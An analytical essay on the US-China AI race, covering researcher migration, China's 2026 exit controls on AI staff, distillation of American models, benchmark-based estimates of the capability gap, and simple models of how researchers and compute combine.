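The South China Morning Post counted dozens of scientists and experts who left the United States and Britain for China in the first half of 2026. Their reasons included insufficient funding and too few chances for Chinese academics to lead projects in the West. Ling Haibin, an AI scientist who created the first mobile app for identifying plants, left Stony Brook University in New York for Westlake University in Hangzhou. Liang Jie, a computer vision scientist whose earlier work at Microsoft was used in Blu-ray discs, also returned to China. Jiang Jianfeng, a chip scientist, moved from MIT to Peking University and was supervising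 doctoral students 18 months after finishing his own doctorate, when it usually takes eight to ten years. The Chinese state can offer such fast promotion because it controls the leading universities.

Dozens of people is a small number across all the sciences, and neither Ling nor Liang came from a laboratory that builds frontier models. Chinese companies have hired people with more relevant experience. ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind in 2025 to lead its research on AI models, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist.

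Some of the best returnees want to build a company. The Straits Times reports that Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, told his doctoral supervisor he would regret it for the rest of his life if he didn't at least try. The government can encourage such people mainly by giving them the freedom to run their companies, which is harder to combine with tight state control than giving out research grants is.

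The Chinese state could easily remove one obstacle for returning researchers by giving former citizens special residence rights. A researcher who has become an American citizen loses Chinese citizenship and generally enters China as a foreigner. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that such a person may need a work permit to live there and may have trouble selling a home or shares acquired as a Chinese citizen. Residence rights would not do much, though, for someone whose partner has a career in California and whose children go to school there.

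### Experience, pay and compute

Chinese engineers have had fewer chances to train very large models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips, while Meta's Llama 3 run used up to 16,384 and stopped about once every three hours. If chips failed at the same rate per chip in other clusters, a run on 2,048 chips would stop about once a day and a run on 100,000 about every half hour. A team that could take its time over repairs on the smaller cluster would have to automate most of them on the larger one.

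Neither the state nor the firms can buy much of this experience. A firm can hire a few engineers who have it and ask them to train the others. The state can take chips from other users to give a team a larger cluster to learn on, but the learning would still take months or years. Travel restrictions by both governments also make it harder for know-how to spread. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at the Singaporean research school RSIS, expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said, meaning the know-how that people seldom write down.

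Chinese firms can close the pay gap for a small group. Giving each of the 356 people credited on DeepSeek's main papers OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million would cost about $530 million, or 3 percent of what Alibaba invested in the year to March 2026. Pay has already become less of a disadvantage. Damien Ma, co-author of the Carnegie study, mentions compensation at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot when explaining why China's AI industry attracts people, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

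Matching American pay across the industry would be much harder. OpenAI pays largely in shares, which cost it little cash and are valuable because investors expect the company to grow. Chinese companies attract far less private investment, and the Manus ban has reduced the chance that an American company will buy out their shareholders. The state could pay salaries directly, but officials would then have to decide which researchers should receive very high pay.

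Chinese employers also have less compute to offer researchers, and neither the firms nor the state can change that soon. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) says in *Two Loops* (2026) that advantages in compute help keep the best American models a step ahead. The Chinese government could give researchers at one favoured laboratory many more chips each, but researchers elsewhere would have fewer. Increasing China's total compute would take better Chinese chips, looser American export controls or very large-scale smuggling.

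### The exit controls of 2026

The Chinese government has also begun to restrict foreign travel by people at private AI companies. This is the clearest sign so far that it will use compulsion to keep talent. It has published a regulation on leaving the country and has reportedly given some people stricter instructions in private.

The regulation, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. Its official aims include protecting travellers' rights and national security, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). The rule that matters most for AI staff, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they have broken rules on export control or technology transfer in ways that may endanger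 the country's industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no time limit for such a ban, although bans for passport fraud, for example, last from six months to three years. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision unless doing so could affect national security, an exception that could cover many AI cases.

Song and Guan stress that the regulation does not require everyone to get permission and the government may not ban people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. But AI engineers can't always tell what would break the rules. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access to a system, or even a conversation, might count as a transfer of controlled technology, and recommend a legal review before an employee joins a foreign competitor. Asia Times (2026) describes the new rules as an attempt to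 stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how.

*《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), from the Japanese trade-security centre CISTEC, interprets the regulation more broadly, as a clear legal basis for banning exit whenever national security may be at risk, even if the person has broken no export rule. It gives the example of Manus's chief executive, whom the authorities reportedly stopped from leaving in March. The regulation's wording fits Song and Guan's narrower reading better, since it requires a violation. In practice the difference may not matter much, because a law in force since 2013 already gave the government a basis for exit bans.

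People need advance permission to leave China only if officials have told them to ask for it. Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had faced travel limits since early 2026. On 28 September it reported that officials had recently told well-known start-up founders and the heads of strategically important companies about wider restrictions. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips, according to a summary of the story in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Bloomberg's sources expect the list to grow.

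정 (2026) points out in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* that similar limits already applied to university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state-owned firms. 黃 (2026) notes in *怕都跑去美國？* that the restrictions are not a general travel ban, and that it is unclear whether they cover the families of all restricted staff. All these accounts rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, so they do not confirm one another. The published regulation contains no such rule for families.

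There is a reasonable case for the controls from Beijing's point of view. A few people hold much of a laboratory's know-how, and they take it with them if they leave. If one of DeepSeek's core researchers joined an American competitor, China would lose a researcher and its rival would gain one. Applying the controls to families makes it harder for researchers to use a conference trip to emigrate. The controls also reduce the pay problem, because a Chinese employer doesn't have to match a Meta offer that the researcher can't accept, though this means researchers bear part of the cost of keeping talent in China by giving up higher pay.

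However, the controls reach people late in their careers. Most Chinese researchers who go abroad leave as students, before any official would consider listing them, and the risk of being listed later gives them a reason to leave early. Bloomberg concluded that people with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving at the start of their careers. Chinese researchers abroad also have to consider that they and their families might not be free to leave again if they return and do well.

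The Carnegie sample gives an idea of how easily these losses could outweigh the gains. It includes about 4,040 people with Chinese first degrees who work in China and 1,820 who work elsewhere. If the controls kept an extra 1 percent of those in China, that would be about 40 people. China would lose roughly as many if the controls deterred about 2 percent of those abroad from returning. The people on the government's list are probably more valuable than the average author, which favours the controls, but so were some returnees, including Yang Zhilin.

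A country that is behind also has more to learn from foreigners than to hide from them. Most Chinese frontier laboratories already publish much about how their models work, so the controls mainly protect the staff themselves and their unwritten knowledge. Staff who miss conferences and visits learn less from those who are ahead.

Whether the controls are worth it depends largely on how long the race lasts. If it ends in two or three years, keeping today's experts matters most, and few of the students who leave now would have become experts in time. If it lasts a decade, losing students and returnees will probably do more harm. The controls are too new for anyone to have measured either effect.

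### Distillation and espionage

Chinese laboratories can also get some of what American researchers know without hiring them. In distillation, developers send many questions to a strong "teacher" model, select good answers and train a weaker "student" model to give similar ones. The teacher replaces some of the experts who would otherwise write solutions to difficult problems. Distillation also saves compute. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can keep the answer to an expensive query and train on it more than once.

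AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents. In a November 2024 experiment, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 Chinese and English examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents that solve programming problems, then training a smaller model on those plans.

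Distillation is legal in itself and common everywhere, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign groups, mainly Chinese, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection, according to ASIS International. On 8 September three U.S. security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. The same month, Anthropic reported more than 23 million requests from Moonshot between May and July and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, according to InternetUA.

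In talks with the U.S. Commerce Department in July, Chinese officials had already called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no firm commitments, according to a U.S. official. Later, China's internet regulator began examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude. Among other things, it worried that confidential Chinese data might have reached an American company.

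The dispute also involves trade policy. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions on companies that distil American models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has pointed out the irony of the complaint, since Anthropic trained its own models on huge amounts of internet data without asking permission. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the accusations as a continuation of older American complaints about stolen technology and predicts that they will lead to export controls and sanctions aimed at models and algorithms.

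It is unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The U.S. official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, because Washington wants to justify restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their work.

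The documents show that distillation is widespread, but they don't show how much it contributed to the best Chinese systems. The experiments Reuters describes mostly produced smaller models or taught new skills to models that were already trained. Anthropic's figures show heavy use of Claude, but not how much the Chinese models improved as a result. A better test would be to cut off most of the access and see whether Chinese progress slowed.

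Espionage could provide more than distillation does. A spy who steals a model's weights gets the whole model, and stolen code or notes might explain how to build the next one. But a team still needs skill to use what it has stolen. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi make this argument about the atomic bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The Soviet Union had detailed American plans from Klaus Fuchs, yet it needed about four years after the war to test a copy, at least as long as the full-scale American project had taken. A shortage of uranium caused part of the delay. China's shortage of advanced chips could similarly limit what its laboratories do with stolen designs.

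### Why copying may not produce a lead

As in Gan's model, a follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. A follower also cannot copy a model that does not exist yet, and it would have to steal one that the leader keeps for its own use.

A simple calculation shows what follows. Let D be the follower's distance behind the leader, in months of the leader's progress. The follower's own research moves at a fraction g of the leader's speed, and copying closes a fraction k of the gap each month. In each month the gap therefore changes by

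1 − g − kD

The gap stops changing when this equals zero, which gives

D = (1 − g) / k

| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Copying closes 5% of the gap a month | 10% a month | 20% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 months behind | 5 months | 2.5 months |
| 75% | 5 months behind | 2.5 months | 1.3 months |
| 90% | 2 months behind | 1 month | 0.5 months |

Better copying shrinks the gap but never closes it while g is below 1. To take the lead, the follower has to do its own research faster than the leader does, and that depends on its researchers and compute. So even if Chinese models stayed only a few months behind for years, that would not show that Chinese laboratories were about to overtake American ones.

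Copying could also speed up or slow down the follower's own research. It might free researchers to try something new instead of repeating work that Americans have already done. But the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers worried that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Which effect is stronger depends partly on what managers reward. A laboratory under pressure to match the latest American model every few months has little reason to let its best people spend a year on an idea that might fail.

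## How much does human talent still decide the race?

By the NeurIPS counts, more top AI researchers work in China than in the United States, yet the best Chinese models are probably still three to seven months behind the best American ones. Compute explains this gap better than talent does, because the United States has received about seven times as much compute as China since 2022. The number of researchers may matter even less once AI does much of the research, although a few people's judgement could then matter more.

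### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) rates a model by which test questions it gets right and how hard they are, then looks for an American model of similar ability. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June, matched the six-month-old GPT-5.2.

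Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July led many people to lower their estimates of the U.S. lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the eight-month lead might have collapsed, and the newsletter Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, instead of six to nine. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

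The model looked weaker in government tests of its hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Writing in *The Epoch Brief* in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) still put the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) six to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

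Other measures give the gap as a percentage. Stanford HAI's 2.7 percent comes from users' votes on the website Arena. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and at about 3 percent by October, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest model scores 46 or 47 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, 11 to 12 points below the leaders. That is a gap of about 20 percent.

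| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's general tests | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months (Chinese models, average since 2023) | 4 months (open-weight models, average since January 2026) |
| Votes on Arena | 1.7% (February 2025) | 2.7% (March 2026) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | 15% (early 2026) | about 3% (October 2026) |
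| Artificial Analysis index | – | about 20% (December 2026) |

### Why the measures disagree

Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their question and asks which is better. Its scores work like chess ratings. In March the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to The Next Web, which means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The 2.7 percent gap is the 39-point difference divided by 1,464, and it has little meaning because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent even though the models hadn't changed. Many users also ask questions that both models can answer well.

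The gap between Chinese and American models is larger on hard tests that developers haven't seen. GLM-5.2 got 98 percent on a set of published school mathematics problems, slightly more than Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 got 42 percent and Mythos Preview got 80. The tests DeepSeek chose for V4 Pro also implied a small gap, of about two months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which is reassuring, but it is part of the U.S. government, which is competing with China, and outsiders can't check its private tests.

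Converting scores into months adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. This is not exactly the gap between Chinese and American models, since some Chinese firms keep their best models closed. Epoch AI also reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two figures can differ because a strong new American model immediately widens the gap in points, while the older model that the trailing developer has matched is still only four months old.

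The time China will take to match today's best American model matters more for the race. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, defines the gap in roughly this way, as the time one country needs to develop the other's capabilities. Nobody can measure that time until China has matched the model. Public tests also miss any stronger models that laboratories keep for their own use. The estimate of three to seven months is therefore a judgement about published models, and it gives more weight to the hard tests than to the votes.

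### Who has the chips

The United States has received 72 percent of all AI compute delivered since 2022, and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Some published figures differ widely because they measure something else. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, attributes 96 percent of the world's AI compute to U.S. firms, but it counts chips by who designed them, so an Nvidia chip in Shanghai counts as American. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, cite an older white paper from a Chinese government institute that gives China 39 percent of "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States 31 percent.

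Some of China's capacity is hard to use. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the same institute, told China Daily that Chinese AI chips often run on different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models to each kind.

Chinese laboratories also rent chips abroad, which the 10 percent figure leaves out. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Washington's November rule now requires an export licence for chips going to an overseas data centre if it offers customers from China and other embargoed countries more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly three times as many chips, though somewhat weaker ones.

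Chinese insiders expect model releases to be delayed. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not do so until 2027. If Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, the time between its top models could grow from six months to a year or more. Such delays would be useful evidence on whether talent or compute matters more, because the laboratories would have largely the same researchers but fewer chips. The evidence would be imperfect because American developers have also made distillation harder, and Chinese insiders have a reason to exaggerate the harm if they want Washington to relax the rule.

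Leaders of Chinese labs have said for years that a shortage of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used most of its compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research on the next generation of models. Brookings, another Washington think tank, names limited compute and capital as the main constraints, especially for start-ups.

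Some Chinese experts also name weaknesses that more chips would not fix, even though chips are a convenient excuse for being behind. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who helped found Zhipu, lists fundamental AI architecture as a weakness alongside high-end chips and wants more breakthroughs to come from China. Yu also thinks China lags in original innovation.

American policy could change the compute gap faster than Chinese factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Nvidia sold a small number before it stopped sales.

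### How people and chips combine

A laboratory needs people to design experiments and chips to run them. Suppose an American laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 700 experiments a month, while a Chinese laboratory has 120 researchers and enough chips for 100. Each researcher can plan and analyse four experiments a month.

| | Experiments the staff can handle | Experiments the chips can run | Experiments completed |
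|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratory, 100 researchers | 400 | 700 | 400 |
| The same with 30 more researchers | 520 | 700 | 520 |
| Chinese laboratory, 120 researchers | 480 | 100 | 100 |
| The same with 30 more researchers | 600 | 100 | 100 |
| Chinese laboratory with twice the chips | 480 | 200 | 200 |

Thirty more researchers would let the American laboratory run 120 more experiments a month, but they would add none at the Chinese laboratory, because its chips limit it to 100. They could still help the Chinese laboratory a little by giving it more ideas to choose from. They might also find ways to run each experiment on fewer chips. Halving the compute per experiment has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese firms as taking this approach. A laboratory short of chips therefore gains more from a few very good researchers than from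 many average ones.

The example is too rigid, since researchers can usually make up for some missing chips. A looser assumption is that research speed rises with the square root of the product of researchers and compute. If China has 19 percent more researchers than the United States, equally good on average, and 10 units of compute to America's 72, its research moves at 41 percent of the American speed. To match that speed without more chips, China would need about seven times as many researchers as the United States has.

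This is enough to explain a gap of several months. In the earlier calculation about copying, a follower that researches at 41 percent of the leader's speed and closes a tenth of the gap each month by copying settles about six months behind. With equal compute, China would do research 9 percent faster than the United States and eventually take the lead. These figures show that the lag could exist even if American researchers had no edge in quality, but they depend on the chosen formula, so they can't prove that there is no such edge.

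Nobody knows how easily researchers can replace chips in practice. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) estimates this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the basic estimate, researchers and compute could replace each other fairly well. In a second estimate, which accounted for the growing size of the models on which laboratories must test ideas, more of one was of little use without more of the other. The second estimate seems closer to how a frontier laboratory works, because some methods work on small models and fail on large ones. But data from four companies is too little to settle the question.

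### When AI does more of the research

The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI could replace the best researchers in 2027, based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Other evidence shows heavy use of AI more clearly than faster progress. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring, but spending doesn't measure results. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate its staff's jobs. Those tasks differ from the work of training models, so the result doesn't contradict the estimate.

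When AI speeds up coding, research speeds up by less, because the researcher still has to decide what to try, wait for the chips and interpret the results. If coding takes 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the whole job goes only 1.7 times as fast.

Waiting for chips matters most for the race between countries. Suppose AI lets every researcher in the example handle three times as many experiments. The American staff could then manage 1,200 a month, but their laboratory would complete only 700 because its chips can't run more. The Chinese laboratory would still complete 100. The American advantage in completed experiments would rise from 4:1 to 7:1, the same as its advantage in chips.

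Some people conclude that compute will replace headcount altogether. An automated AI researcher is a program running on chips, so a country with seven times the compute can run about seven times as many copies. If each percent of the world's AI compute could run 1,000 copies, the United States would have 72,000 and China 10,000. China's lead of about 1,640 NeurIPS authors would then hardly matter. American laboratories could also use their best models for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories would have to rely on weaker ones. Stealing the model weights would give Chinese laboratories the better models, but they would still have fewer chips to run them on.

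Others expect a few people's judgement to become more valuable. If AI writes the code and runs the tests, the person who decides what to test directs far more work. A research director who raised the share of experiments that prove useful from 10 to 12 percent would add eight useful results a month in a laboratory that runs 400 experiments, and 80 in one that runs 4,000. Losing one such person could then hurt a laboratory badly, and Beijing's exit controls on a small number of experts would make more sense than they do now.

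The judgement argument also favours American firms, as long as they keep their lead in compute. The same director would add only two useful results a month in the Chinese laboratory with its 100 experiments, so an ambitious person has good reason to work where there is more compute. But American firms would depend heavily on keeping those few people, some of whom come from China, so a harsh visa decision or a dispute with the Pentagon would hurt them more than the compute argument implies.

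Which argument is right depends mainly on timing. Human judgement becomes more valuable while AI does the routine work and people still choose better experiments than AI. Once AI chooses as well as the best people, their judgement loses value and compute matters more. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the period in which a few people matter most could be short. On either argument, a country's number of conference authors becomes a less useful guide to the race each year.

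### A simulation in which China gains

Qian and Liu, at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, reach a more hopeful result for China. Their simulation is about national economic output, not about who builds the best model, though a richer economy could pay for more chips. When AI only helps human workers, the United States gains more and both countries' output levels off. When AI agents become producers in their own right, China's output grows faster than America's. The formula for that case adds what humans produce to what agents produce:

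output = φ_H × N^α × [(1 − ω)R]^(1 − α) + φ_A × A^α × [ωR(1 + δs)]^(1 − α)

N is the number of workers, A is the number of AI agents, and R is the country's capital, of which AI uses a share ω. The two φ terms are the efficiency of humans and of AI, and α is the weight of labour relative to capital. As AI matures, s rises from 0 to 1 and AI's capital becomes up to 20 percent more productive (δ = 0.2).

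China does well mainly because it starts with 149.5 million agents and the United States with 44.5 million. Qian and Liu derive these numbers from how many people use generative AI, but they count differently in each country. For China they multiply all 230 million users by the share of organisations that use AI, while for the United States they count only employees who have used it at work. China then adds 5 million agents a year and the United States about 1.5 million.

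Even so, American output stays higher throughout the basic version of the simulation. China can overtake when Qian and Liu let the efficiency of its AI rise towards the American level, which they hold constant. They base this on benchmark gaps that shrank between 2023 and 2024. They also let the number of agents China adds each year grow, using sales of industrial robots as a guide to the spread of software. Their assumptions therefore already include part of the catching up that the simulation seems to predict.

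The formula also leaves out the chips that agents run on. With the starting values, and 15 percent of capital going to AI in both countries, it puts Chinese output at 88 percent of American output. Dividing the same 194 million agents between the countries in proportion to their compute, instead of their users, lowers that to about 45 percent.
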